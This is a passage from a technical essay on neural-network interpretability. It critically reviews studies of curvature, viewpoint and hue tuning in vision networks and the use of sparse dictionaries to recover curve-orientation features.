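where p_i is the list of responses to all the shapes at position i and the sums run over pairs of positions. The score is 1 if the relative responses to the shapes are the same everywhere and 0 if they are unrelated. Unit 113 scored about 0.7. Only the four deepest layers, Conv5 to FC8, had medians near or above that of 39 V4 cells. The best unit on both tests, unit 3591 of FC7, scored 0.91 with a curvature correlation of 0.77. It responded most to photographs of starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears.

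Curvature doesn't fully explain a unit's responses, even if the unit passes both tests. Among the ten most V4-like units in each layer, the best photograph excited those in Conv2 to Conv4 about twice as strongly as the best shape, those in FC6 and FC7 four to five times as strongly, and those in FC8 more than eight times as strongly. Pospisil and colleagues suspect that the deep units also depend on texture, color and context, and they recommend units in Conv3 to Conv5 as models of V4. They told reviewers that only a minority of units match the model once one considers position, photographs and response strength together.

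### Does convolution guarantee the result?

The journal's reviewers were not surprised by the position result, arguing that convolutional networks are designed to tolerate local changes in position. Pospisil and colleagues replied that the untrained network has the same design but did much worse. Its fully connected units very rarely reached the median score of those in the trained network.

The reply is convincing because convolution guarantees equivariance, which is different from what the experiment measured. Suppose a unit's responses along one row of its grid are (0, 8, 0, 0). If the shape moves one grid step to the right, they become (0, 0, 8, 0). The response at the second position falls from 8 to 0, while the maximum over the row stays at 8. The maximum would stay the same with any weights, including random ones, so its stability is not evidence of what the network learned. Pospisil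 and colleagues kept reading the same central position, where convolution does not guarantee a stable response. Pooling over neighboring positions helps with small shifts, but the fully connected layers could have given every position unrelated weights.

The objection would hold if someone had averaged a unit's activations over its whole grid and reported that the average didn't depend on position, because the architecture would have produced most of that result.

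### Units with several peaks

Rotating whole objects gives messier tuning curves. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex and convolutional networks* (Tripp, 2016) compares AlexNet and VGG-16 with published recordings from monkey inferotemporal cortex, the area that V4 feeds. Most inferotemporal cells respond best around one orientation of an object, with a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve. A minority respond to two views 180 degrees apart, and very few respond equally to all views.

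Tripp rotated a bent-wire object, a scooter and a human head in depth, as if on a turntable, and recorded responses in the last three layers of both networks. Most of the plotted units had broad response curves with several peaks. The scooter gave the same result as the wire even though scooters are an ImageNet category, so the networks' unfamiliarity with the objects can't be the whole reason. Most of the units shown from AlexNet's second-to-last layer also had several peaks when photographs of a staple, a shoe, a car and a banana were rotated in the image plane.

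Each plot shows example curves from the first ten units whose peak response exceeded a threshold, so the plots don't show how many units respond in these ways. The stimuli only approximate those the monkeys saw. Tripp also smoothed the curves by averaging neighboring points, which would tend to hide narrow peaks.

Several peaks are a serious problem for the explanation "this unit detects object X in one pose". Suppose a unit's response to a scooter peaks at 10 at 0 degrees, 8 at 140 degrees and 7 at 250 degrees. A researcher who looks only at the images with the strongest responses will see scooters at 0 degrees and conclude that the unit detects scooters in that pose. This explanation identifies the highest peak correctly, but it predicts almost no response at the other two angles, where the unit sends later layers 80% and 70% as much input as it does at 0 degrees.

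The right replacement for the label depends on what causes the extra peaks. The unit may detect a part, such as a wheel or a handlebar, that looks similar from several directions, as with the shape that has a point at both ends. It may combine detectors for different poses. Or it may respond to unrelated patterns in the rotated object, especially when a photograph is turned to an angle that is rare in training. The tuning curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Covering the suspected part at each peak would help, because all the peaks should disappear if the unit detects a single shared part.

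### Left and right profiles

One pattern with two peaks has a well-developed explanation. In AL, a region of the macaque brain that specializes in faces, many cells respond alike to left and right profiles but differently to a frontal view. Tripp saw similar curves for heads in both networks. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-step mechanism.

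Rotation in depth is usually not an operation on pixels, because it reveals surfaces that were hidden. But if an object's left and right halves match, turning it from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right has the same effect as flipping the picture. Learning to recognize such objects, they argue, makes the late convolutional layers equivariant to flips, so a mirrored image gives a mirrored grid of responses. The next layer then pools over positions. If f gives the grids, g is the flip and h is an average over positions, then

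h(f(gx)) = h(g f(x)) = h(f(x)).

Suppose a unit that detects noses gives (0, 0, 8, 0) for one profile, (0, 8, 0, 0) for the other and (0, 3, 3, 0) for a frontal view. The averages are 2, 2 and 1.5, so the pooled response does not change when the profile is flipped, but it still depends on the view.

This mechanism isn't specific to faces, so the same tuning should appear for any object with matching halves. Farzmahdi and colleagues rendered 25 examples from each of nine classes, each from nine viewpoints. For every layer of AlexNet, they tabulated how much the responses differed between each pair of views, then correlated that table with a copy in which each view was swapped with its mirror image. A score of 1 means that the layer responds alike to mirrored views but differently to others.

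Faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals scored below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and above 0.6 from FC6 on. An untrained network did not show this jump. Fruits and flowers scored low in every layer, since they look much the same from all sides and have little view tuning to measure. Cars and boats scored high from the start, even without training, which Farzmahdi and colleagues attribute to their similar fronts and backs. They measured the objects' symmetry to explain these differences, so the results for fruits, flowers, cars and boats are weaker support than if they had been predicted beforehand.

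Retraining gave a cleaner test. The researchers trained four small networks of the same design and tested them on the rendered objects.

| Training images | Treatment of mirror images | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classes of animals and vehicles, no faces | no special treatment | considerable |
| House-number digits | no special treatment | very low |
| Digits, half of them flipped | a flipped 7 still counts as a 7 | considerable |
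| The same digits, half of them flipped | a flipped 7 belongs to a new class | low |

The last two networks were trained on the same images, none of which showed faces. Only the labels differed, so the need to ignore flips must have produced the tuning. Replacing FC6 with a plain average over positions gave nearly the same scores, which supports the pooling step too.

Farzmahdi and colleagues then looked for the parts of the image that produced the tuning. Keeping only the most influential quarter of an object's pixels preserved the tuning, and graying out those pixels destroyed it. Moving the remaining patches to random places made little difference. A unit with matching peaks for the two profiles may therefore need only a few local parts, in any arrangement, in which case "detects a face in profile" would overstate what it does.

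The score has two limitations. First, it describes a whole layer, and individual units vary. Other researchers had reported mirror-symmetric units in untrained networks, and Farzmahdi and colleagues confirmed that they exist, though under a stricter criterion the first fully connected layer had more than twice as many after training as before. Second, similarities between responses can change even when the units encode the stimuli equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four units whose preferred angles are 90 degrees apart. If all four preferred angles shift by φ, the similarity between responses to two stimuli 90 degrees apart is sin φ cos φ, which ranges from 0 to 0.5, although the units encode the angle equally well throughout. Perfect mirror symmetry would still score 1, but intermediate scores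 could depend partly on which angles the researcher tested. Tuning curves for single units show such a shift directly.

The mechanism also predicts mirror-symmetric cells for objects other than faces in the corresponding parts of the monkey brain. Farzmahdi and colleagues left testing this prediction to future recordings.

### Vision transformers

AlexNet and VGG-16 are now of historical interest, and their results may not carry over to vision transformers. Reviewers asked Farzmahdi and colleagues to include a transformer as a stress test. The convolutional networks they added, including the more recent ConvNeXt, all scored highest around the fully connected or average-pooling layers, but the transformer did not show this pattern. That fits the mechanism, since a standard vision transformer classifies an image from one extra token instead of averaging over positions. But transformers differ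 from convolutional networks in many other ways, so a better test would compare two transformers that differ only in pooling.

*Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested newer transformers on pairs of images in which the second showed either the same object rotated or its mirror image. The images included block figures rotated in three dimensions, text, and realistic tabletop scenes. CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without class labels, captured the geometry better than transformers trained to classify. Middle layers did better than final ones, and larger rotations made the task harder.

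This measures what a whole layer's responses reveal about an object's pose. A layer can distinguish poses even if every unit in it has several peaks, because the combination of responses can differ between poses. The result therefore doesn't support one-pose labels for single units, but it suggests running rotation sweeps on the middle layers of these models, which retain more pose information.

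## Changing hue: tests of color mechanisms

A unit that responds to a photograph of a strawberry may depend on its color in one of three ways. It may be indifferent to color and respond to the shape or the seeds. It may be tuned to red, so that other hues fail to excite it. Or it may be opponent, meaning that red excites it while the opposite hue, cyan, inhibits it. Suppose the unit's value before ReLU is 2 when the image is black. This is its baseline. The three explanations then predict hue tuning curves like these:

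| Explanation | Red | Yellow | Green | Cyan | Blue | Magenta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to color | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tuned to red | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Opponent, red against cyan | 8 | 5 | −1 | −4 | −1 | 5 |

The tuned and opponent units both respond most strongly to red and differ only in their responses to hues that don't excite them. ReLU can hide this difference. Here it changes the opponent unit's response to cyan from −4 to 0, which is still below the baseline of 2, but if the baseline were 0, both units would give 0 for cyan.

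Hue-tuned units can be built from color-opponent units. *Color-opponent mechanisms for local hue encoding in a hierarchical framework* (Mehrani, Mouraviev and colleagues, 2017) describes a model of monkey color vision with weights set by hand. The early layers contain opponent units with broad tuning curves. Later units combine several of these and have narrower curves, each centered on one of six hues. A network could therefore have opponent units in one layer and units that are tuned to a hue but not opponent in the next.

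### Why the most exciting images are not enough

To call a unit opponent, one has to know what inhibits it. The images that excite it most aren't enough, because they are red for both a unit tuned to red and an opponent unit excited by red. Rafegas and Vanrell (2018) called units double opponent if they were selective for two roughly opposite hues, such as red and cyan. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, object that such a unit may respond to both colors without distinguishing them.

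The same limitation applies to the color selectivity index of Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*. They collect up to 100 image patches that strongly excite a unit and average them, giving more weight to stronger responses. They then find the direction v in which the colors of this average picture vary most and compare it with the direction b that runs from black to white:

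index = (1/90) × arccos(b · v / ‖b‖‖v‖),

with the angle in degrees. If the average picture varies only between light and dark, the index is 0. If it varies only in color, the index is 1, and a direction halfway between gives 0.5. In VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers, about 40% of units in the first layer were color selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper ones. The network clearly relied on color, since turning the test images gray raised its error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%.

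The index helps find candidates for a sweep with little computation, but calculating it doesn't involve changing any colors. A ladybug detector would get a high score because ladybugs are red, even if it responded just as strongly to a gray ladybug. A unit that responds strongly to both red and green patches might get a low score because their average is a dull brown. *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (Flachot, 2022) makes similar objections about biased datasets and blurred averages.

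Estimates of the share of color-sensitive units also vary with the method. *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, by Engilberge and colleagues, counted units whose average activation changed significantly when the images were converted to gray. According to Flachot, less than 15% of units in every layer of AlexNet and VGG-19 met this criterion, possibly because the test images showed things like planes and sheep, which color does little to help identify.

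### Gratings, flat colors and a black baseline

Harris and colleagues measured inhibition directly. Their networks have two convolutional layers that represent the retina, up to four that represent the visual cortex, and then fully connected layers. The second layer has 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units, and a narrow one is a bottleneck because everything the later layers receive passes through it. With ten repeats of each combination of six widths and five depths, a full set has 300 networks. They trained a full set under each of eight conditions and a smaller set of 90 on ImageNet, for a total of 2,490 networks.

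Each unit went through two sweeps. One used gray gratings, patterns of light and dark stripes, at many angles, stripe widths and phases. The other used flat colors at all 360 whole-degree hues, with full saturation and a lightness of 0.5 in HSL. The response to a black image served as the baseline, and the rules were the same for both sweeps:

- A unit is opponent if at least one stimulus raises its response above the baseline and at least one lowers it below.
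- It is non-opponent if the stimuli change its response in one direction only.
- It is unresponsive if nothing changes its response.

A unit that is opponent for both gratings and hues counts as double opponent.

Harris and colleagues made a picture of each unit in a network with a four-unit bottleneck, using the unit's gradient, which shows how each pixel would affect its response. The sweeps contradicted these pictures. Three of them looked like gray edge filters, but the hue sweep showed that all three units were color opponent. The fourth suggested a center of one color with a surround of another, but that unit was non-opponent. Its response peaked at blue and was above the baseline for every hue and grating.

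The choice of black as a baseline matters because any color is also brighter than black. Take a unit with weights of 6, 1 and 1 for red, green and blue, where each channel runs from 0 to 1. Its response is 6 to red, 2 to cyan, 4 to medium gray and 0 to black. Red and cyan both excite it relative to black, so it counts as non-opponent, but relative to gray, cyan inhibits it. Brightness also affects the tuning curves of units with no preferred hue. A unit that adds up the three channels responds twice as much to yellow, cyan and magenta, which fill two channels, as to red, green and blue, which fill one, so its tuning curve in this sweep has three equal peaks.

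### What a bottleneck does

In networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a narrow bottleneck, the vast majority of second-layer units were spatially opponent, and most third-layer units were not. Color opponency followed the same pattern, with the share of color-opponent units approaching 100% in the second layer at a width of one and falling in the third. With wider second layers, up to half of the units were non-opponent for hue. At a width of one, each network has only one second-layer unit, so the near-100% figure rests on ten units at each depth.

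Units in the third layer still responded most strongly to certain hues, and opponency returned in the fourth. Harris and colleagues suggest that the third layer preserves the opponent code and derives specific hues from it, much as the later units in Mehrani and colleagues' model do. Opponency also depended on a layer's place in the network, rising in the second-to-last convolutional layer and dropping in the last.

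The other training conditions show how much of this depends on the images and the task.

| Training images | Result |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 in gray | spatial opponency much as before |
| CIFAR-10 with color channels shuffled at random | most color opponency gone, spatial opponency remains |
| CIFAR-10 cut into squares and rearranged | less of both kinds |
| CIFAR-10 in CIELAB, a color space with opponent axes | nearly the same pattern as with RGB |
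| House numbers | much spatial opponency in the second layer, little color opponency |
| Natural scenes in six classes | many opponent units, but a drop in the third layer only at a width of one |
| ImageNet | a rise at narrow widths that fades quickly as the layer widens |

Shuffling the channels is the most informative of these tests. The images keep all their pixel values, but a channel no longer reliably holds the same color, and color opponency disappears. The ImageNet result is harder to judge because those networks reached an accuracy of only 5 to 20%. The scene classifiers reached up to 80%, so they are better evidence that the loss of opponency in the third layer isn't general.

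Another set of networks learned from images with every hue shifted by 90 degrees. After ordinary training, some units preferred a hue between orange and red. With the shifted images, this preference moved by exactly 90 degrees, to green, so it came from the photographs. Most other preferences settled on the nearest hue at which each RGB channel is either at its maximum or at zero, so they depend on how RGB encodes color as well as on what the photographs show.

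The control with untrained networks does not strongly support Harris and colleagues' conclusion that training produces all color opponency. They report that random starting weights never produced it. But if a first-layer unit's total weights for red, green and blue have random signs, all three signs agree only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one pure color raises the sum and another lowers it, so about three quarters of such units should be color opponent before ReLU. A likely reason for finding none is that the biases started at zero. Every unit would then respond to a black image with zero, and ReLU would prevent any color from lowering the response further.

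A second control, which used random weights with the same mean and variance as a trained network's, avoids at least part of this problem. Many units were unresponsive, and some were opponent units, but the opponent units were not organized by layer. This supports the conclusion that training produces the organization, but not that it produces every opponent unit.

### The sensitivity of a whole layer

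People notice small changes in some hues more easily than in others. Harris and colleagues looked for an equivalent in their networks by adding up the responses of the second layer and computing how fast the total changes with hue:

S(h) = d/dh [sum of all responses to a flat image of hue h].

Narrow, deep networks gave nearly straight lines, so the total is at most a quadratic function of hue within each stretch of the wheel. Wide, shallow networks gave irregular curves. These networks were less sensitive near the hues that many units preferred, as expected, because a tuning curve is flat at its peak.

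The curves also have breaks in slope at multiples of 60 degrees, which come from converting HSL to RGB. Only the green channel changes between red and yellow, and only the red channel changes between yellow and green. The opponent unit in the first table has weights of 6, −3 and −3 and a bias of 2, so its slope is −3/60 = −0.05 per degree up to yellow and −6/60 = −0.1 after it. At cyan, the slope jumps from −0.05 to +0.05. This unit is linear, and the breaks would appear in any network, so only the shape of the curve between them is evidence about the network.

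Adding up the responses before taking the slope can hide the tuning of individual units. If six units prefer six evenly spaced hues, one unit's response can fall as the next one's rises, leaving the total unchanged. The layer's sensitivity would then be zero even though every unit was sharply tuned. Taking the slope of each unit's response first, and then adding up the absolute values, would avoid this.

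Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, compared whole networks with human vision more directly. Around each of 18 reference colors, they sampled 500 others, half of them too similar to the reference for people to distinguish. They compared this half with the 250 colors that a network represented most similarly to the reference, and scored the network by dividing the overlap between the two sets by their union. The best of more than 50 networks scored about 0.22. But 250 colors picked at random would score about 0.33, because they would share about 125 with the human set, out of 375 in the union. Scores below chance suggest that the calculation differed from the description, so the ranking of the networks is hard to trust. Their maps are more useful and show that similarity falls off at different rates around different hues.

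### Turning hue and orientation together

Flat colors and gray gratings can miss a unit that depends on color contrast. The unit in the earlier example subtracts the redness on its right from the redness on its left, with red as 5, gray as 0 and cyan as −5. It gives 5 − 5 = 0 for flat red and 0 for a gray grating at every angle. The rules above would class this unit as unresponsive, and InceptionV1 has many like it. Flachot also points out that the gratings contained no color contrast.

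A joint sweep solves this. The image is half colored and half gray, and the researcher varies both the hue of the colored half and its position. As derived earlier, changing both by 180 degrees should bring back the original response. The predicted values before ReLU are:

| Hue of the colored half | Color on the left (0°) | Color at the top (90°) | Color on the right (180°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (0°) | 5 | 0 | −5 |
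| Yellow-green (90°) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyan (180°) | −5 | 0 | 5 |

A unit tuned to red alone would give 5 in all three cells of the top row and 0 in the rest, so its responses would differ from the contrast unit's in two cells of the top row and two corners of the bottom row. Cyan on the right is the most decisive cell, because a red-tuned unit would not respond there. Red on the right is weaker evidence, because a red-tuned unit that mostly covers the left half of the patch would also fail to respond there.

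The negative corners matter too. A detector of vertical edges of any color would respond in all four corners, including the two where the contrast unit is inhibited. A simple score combines the corners:

[r(red, left) + r(cyan, right) − r(red, right) − r(cyan, left)] / 4.

It is 5 for the contrast unit and 0 for both the red-tuned unit and the edge detector.

Brightness could still produce a false success. Cyan at full strength is about 3.7 times as bright as red, and a medium gray can lie between them. Red to the left of gray and gray to the left of cyan are then both darker on the left, so a detector of black-and-white edges would match the predicted sign in every corner. Repeating the grid with grays of matching brightness, the rough check described earlier, should give values near zero for a true color-contrast unit. It's safer to also repeat the color grid at several brightness levels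 and check that the signs stay the same.

### Recoloring photographs

Units in deep layers often respond weakly to such simple images, so tests on them usually start from photographs. In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) searched the 1.2 million ImageNet training images for the patch that most strongly activated each unit of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19. They divided each patch into segments by color, then changed one segment's hue or chroma (its distance from gray) while keeping the light and dark structure, and so the shape the unit prefers, the same.

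In all three networks, units that respond to one hue throughout their patch became less common in deeper layers, while units that compare hues between segments became more common. Preferred hues were spread widely in early layers and fell mainly along a blue-orange axis in late ones. Some deep units responded to two hues in the same segment, usually about 180 degrees apart.

The comparison with gray is the most direct test of the three explanations. Choosing patches for their strong responses favors the original color, just as it favors the original angle in a rotation sweep, but it does not determine how a wrong hue compares with gray. A unit merely tuned to red should respond equally to green and gray segments, whereas an opponent unit should respond less to a hue that inhibits it than to gray. Flachot reports that a wrong hue tended to lower the response more than gray did, which favors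 opponency.

The networks' accuracy fits this less well. It was lowest when hues were about 90 degrees from the original, lower even than for gray images. With simple opponent units, accuracy should be lowest at 180 degrees. With units that respond to two opposite hues, it should be lowest at 90 degrees, and since the deep layers contain such units, they may partly explain the result.

These results are harder to interpret than those of a rotation sweep, because tilting a camera can rotate a strawberry in a photograph but can't make it blue. If a deep unit stops responding to the blue strawberry, it may be tuned to red, or it may depend on earlier strawberry detectors that have stopped responding. *Color Representation in CNNs* (Rafegas and Vanrell, 2017) describes color and shape as strongly entangled in deeper layers, so the second explanation is a serious concern. Recoloring things that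 come in many colors, such as cars and balloons, can reduce this concern. A unit that prefers red in all of them is much more likely to be tuned to hue.

Colors are also unevenly distributed in photographs. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) simulated how the cones of the human eye would respond to 503 calibrated photographs. Most pixels were close to gray. Strong colors were more common than a bell curve would predict, but only in certain directions in color space, and the distribution differed between opposite directions. The colors of objects are even more uneven. *The “super-importance of hue” in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* found that object colors in several image databases were overwhelmingly orangish.

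A network trained on such images is less likely to learn a purple version of a unit than an orange one. An incomplete family of hue units may therefore reflect the training data, even if the proposed mechanism is right for the units that exist. Equal steps in hue may also have unequal effects on the network. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, by De Vries and colleagues, found that a network trained on ImageNet represents color in categories. A 20-degree step may then have little effect within a category and a much larger one across a border, which would cause a sudden drop in the tuning curve of a unit in a later layer.

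### Transformers and sparse dictionaries

Recent work on transformers has mostly measured color in whole layers or outputs. Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, adapted a vision transformer to estimate the angles of drawn lines. Its mean error was 38 degrees for blue lines and 27 for orange. This is weak evidence for color tuning, because blue is much darker than orange and a blue line would be harder to see on a dark background. The medians were also much closer, at 7.2 and 5.3 degrees, so a minority of large errors produced most of the difference in means.

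The results of color tests can also depend on the stimulus. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) compared the color representations of eleven vision encoders with human judgments, on both flat patches and shaded spheres. One version of CLIP scored 0.40 on the patches and 0.56 on the spheres, while a large model trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images scored about 0.67 on both. A network that looks insensitive to color on flat patches may therefore do better when the color belongs to an object.

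*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (Santamaria, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual sweep. It studies autoencoders, which compress an image into a small grid of channels and then rebuild it, by adding a constant to one channel and looking at how the rebuilt image changes. With only three channels, one controlled brightness and the other two controlled opponent color axes. With more channels, each usually changed a mixture of colors, so the opponent axes were directions across several channels. Small constants affected only color, but larger ones also altered edges and textures. A hue tuning curve for a single channel would miss much of this structure.

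Sparse dictionaries could recover such directions, but *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) measured tuning curves of SAE features in vision transformers by varying orientation, phase and stripe width, but not hue. Its selectivity index would work for hue with a small change, because hue repeats after 360 degrees and a stripe's orientation after 180. However, the index would not detect opponency, because the calculation first subtracts the lowest value of the tuning curve. An opponent unit therefore scores the same as a unit whose responses are all 10 higher and never fall below the baseline.

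An SAE feature's strength also can't be negative, so an opponent axis may appear as two separate features. Belsten and colleagues found this in a sparse model of color alone. When they gave it six directions and allowed no negative strengths, it learned red, green, blue, yellow, black and white, and opposite directions suppressed each other. A standard SAE computes all its features in one pass, without that competition, so its encoder weights would have to keep red and green apart. Sweeping hue while recording one feature would show only a tuning curve. To find the opponency, a researcher would have to record both features before ReLU, where green should push the red feature below its baseline.

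## Rotation sweeps applied to sparse dictionaries

The tuning curve of an SAE feature depends on both the network and the size and sparsity penalty chosen for the dictionary, because other choices would have produced other features. A rotation sweep therefore tests the network and the dictionary together.

If the dictionary rebuilds the layer's activations well, simple arithmetic also ties the features' tuning curves to the units'. Write z_i(θ) for the strength of feature i when a curve is at angle θ, and w_iu for the weight of unit u in that feature's direction. Then

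response of unit u at θ ≈ constant + sum over i of z_i(θ) × w_iu.

Each unit's tuning curve is a weighted sum of the features' tuning curves. Many sets of features can produce the same unit curves, so matching the curves measured in the sweep doesn't identify a unique set.

### Features in the gaps

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained SAEs on each of the network's first five layers. In mixed3b, the SAE covered only the units with 5×5 filters, where most of the curve detectors are. Gorton trained it on ten positions per ImageNet photograph, sampled in proportion to their activity because most positions show background and barely activate the layer.

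Gorton then drew curves over a range of orientations and radii, as Cammarata and colleagues had, and recorded how the SAE features responded. Some features closely matched known curve detectors. Others peaked at orientations between those where the ten units peaked.

An SAE's only input is the layer's activations, so the layer must distinguish curves at those orientations. The two units on either side of a gap probably aren't enough to produce a feature that peaks there. Suppose they prefer 0 and 72 degrees and have the idealized tuning curve from earlier, with responses of 10, 7, 2 and 0 at distances of 0, 18, 36 and 54 degrees. Their summed response is 10 for a curve at 0 degrees, 7 at 18 and 4 at 36, so a feature that added them would dip in the gap instead of peaking. The new features more likely also use other units, such as the double curve detectors.

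Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic survey. The plots show only some of the new curve features. Features that peak in a gap are easy to select from a dictionary that contains them, so a plot of the preferred orientation of every curve feature in the dictionary would be more informative.

Two of the other examples suggest tests worth running. Unit 44 of conv2d1 had been hard to classify, and the SAE breaks it into color contrast, complex Gabor filters and brightness gradients of several orientations. A detector of one brightness gradient should peak once per full turn, a much clearer prediction than anyone could make for the whole unit. In mixed3b, unit 376 responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side. The SAE splits it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one at the same orientation. Rotation can't separate these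 two features, but replacing the fur with another texture should.

### Splitting a double curve detector

When the SAE split unit 359, it left a double-curve feature, which Gorton suspected was a failure of the SAE. To check, Gorton trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of the left-curve and right-curve features rose.

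A small example shows why the penalty has this effect. Suppose a left curve gives the double unit a response of 3 and a second unit a response of 4, while a right curve gives the double unit 3 and a third unit 4. A dictionary with one direction for each unit needs strengths of 3 and 4 to rebuild either curve, for a total of 7. A dictionary with one direction for each curve needs a single strength of √(3² + 4²) = 5. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the penalty is 7λ for the first dictionary and 5λ for the second.

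The penalty therefore rewards the split regardless of how later layers use the double unit. Gorton's result is consistent with unit 359 helping to represent two separate features, but it would be stronger evidence if the unit's outgoing weights also supported this. If the next layer nearly always combines unit 359 with other left-curve units or with other right-curve units, the split describes something the network does. If some later units use it alone, as a detector of either curve, the leftover feature may be real.

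### How many curve features are there?

The number of tuned features can also depend on the dictionary's size. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes SAEs trained on points from a circle. The circle is a simple feature manifold, the curve or surface that a feature traces out in activation space when it takes a continuous range of values, such as an angle. Although a circle has no natural parts, SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features divided it into progressively narrower arcs, one per feature.

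The sparsity penalty again explains most of this. If n directions are evenly spaced around the circle, a point halfway between two of them needs a total strength of

1 / cos(180°/n),

which is 1.41 for 4 directions, 1.08 for 8 and 1.01 for 24. More directions keep lowering the penalty, though by less and less. An SAE with 24 features would give 24 neat tuning curves that together cover every orientation, and none of the borders between them would come from the data.

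SAEs may not tile shapes in real networks. When the points also varied in their distance from the center, the SAEs did not tile the shape, and making them larger soon stopped improving the loss. Curves in photographs vary in this way, since some are faint and others clear. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real networks resemble.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two alternatives to tiling. In the first, a compact group of features acts as coordinates for the whole shape, and every feature in the group is active throughout. In the second, which they call dilution, the SAE mixes tiling with the first alternative, using many redundant features that overlap to varying degrees. In synthetic data made by adding up four shapes at a time, the result depended on how many features the SAE could use at once. A very low limit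 broke the shapes into fragments, a limit near four gave compact groups, and a high limit gave dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of this work was done, reports that SAEs trained on real networks show dilution.

Low reconstruction error is compatible with all three outcomes. Bhalla and colleagues add that several tilings of the same shape can be equally valid, so SAEs trained from different random starting points may disagree without any of them being wrong. An easy test for the curve features would be to train several SAEs of different sizes on mixed3b, run the same sweep on each, and compare the angles at which the features peak. Those angles would more likely come from the network if the peaks stayed in place across SAEs, and from the dictionary if they moved or multiplied.

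Some SAE features would probably keep the same directions, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. This gives the directions of single units a special role that they wouldn't have in a plain circle. Gorton's finding that some SAE features match known curve detectors is consistent with this.

### One block for the whole circle

*Structuring Sparsity* starts from the suspicion that curve orientation is one continuous feature, which both units and SAE features cut into pieces. It introduces the block-sparse featurizer (BSF), a dictionary that groups its directions into blocks. An SAE decides separately whether to use each direction, whereas a BSF decides once for each block. The simplest versions work as follows:

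1. A linear encoder gives each block a short list of numbers, which may be negative.
2. The BSF computes the size of each block, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
3. It keeps a fixed number of the largest blocks and sets the rest to zero.
4. It multiplies the remaining numbers by their directions and adds up the results.

A block with two directions can represent a curve at any orientation. If a curve at angle θ has strength s, the block's numbers can be (s cos θ, s sin θ). For a strength of 10, that gives (10, 0) at 0 degrees, (0, 10) at 90 and (−10, 0) at 180. The length of this vector is the curve's strength, which is 10 at every angle, and its direction gives the orientation. An SAE with a ReLU can't have an activation of −10, so it needs another feature for the curve at 180 degrees.

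The researchers predicted from this that if orientation is one continuous feature, a single block should stay active at every orientation, even where units and SAE features each respond to only part of the range. They gave each block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, and rotated the drawn curves through a full turn. One block responded at every orientation.

The prediction could have failed, because the BSF had to learn which directions belong together and might have spread the curves over several blocks. But the measurement also made an unbroken ring more likely, since a block's size combines 16 numbers and falls to zero only if all of them do. The same measure computed for the ten original curve detectors would also show a response at most orientations, with dips at the gaps. The unbroken ring in the plot is therefore less surprising and less interesting than the grouping.

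### Harmonics

The sweep also shows how the block encodes orientation. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the activations moves along a closed path and returns to its starting point. Any such path is a sum of simpler repeating motions called harmonics. The first harmonic completes one cycle per turn of the curve, the second completes two and the third three. A response that follows only the first harmonic has one peak per turn, while one that follows only the second has two equal peaks, 180 degrees apart. For a single response r, the sum is

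r(θ) = a₀ + a₁ cos(θ − φ₁) + a₂ cos(2θ − φ₂) + a₃ cos(3θ − φ₃) + …

where each a gives the strength of a harmonic and each φ sets the position of its peaks. Leaving out the constant a₀, the squares of the other strengths show how the variance divides among the harmonics.

In the curve block, the first three harmonics carry 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. If the response were a perfect circle, the first would carry all of it. Harmonics can describe any response, including noise, so the researchers ran a control in which they kept the first harmonic of the network's response to the curves, replaced the rest with random noise of equal variance, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third harmonics then carried about 0.04% each. The real figures were 470 and 314 times as large, so noise can't explain them.

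However, the control does not rule out ordinary curve detectors with one peak each, which are a more likely explanation and would also produce strong second and third harmonics. The noise took a new random value at each of 1,800 angles, a fifth of a degree apart, which spreads its variance over 900 harmonics. Real responses change much more smoothly, so their variance must be concentrated in the first few.

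The idealized tuning curve makes this concrete. Sampled every 18 degrees, its k-th harmonic has a strength proportional to

10 + 14 cos(18k°) + 4 cos(36k°).

This gives 26.6, 22.6, 17.0 and 11.1 for the first four harmonics. The first column below shows each harmonic's share, which is its squared value divided by the sum of the squares for all harmonics. A family of identical, evenly spaced detectors has the same shares as one detector, because rotating a tuning curve shifts its harmonics but does not change their strengths.

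| Harmonic | Idealized one-peak detectors | Network's response to curves | Curve block | Control with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 43.6% | 58.9% | 65.6% |
| Second | 31% | 25.9% | 18.3% | 0.04% |
| Third | 17% | 16.8% | 12.0% | 0.04% |
| Fourth | 7% | 7.4% | 7.2% | 0.04% |

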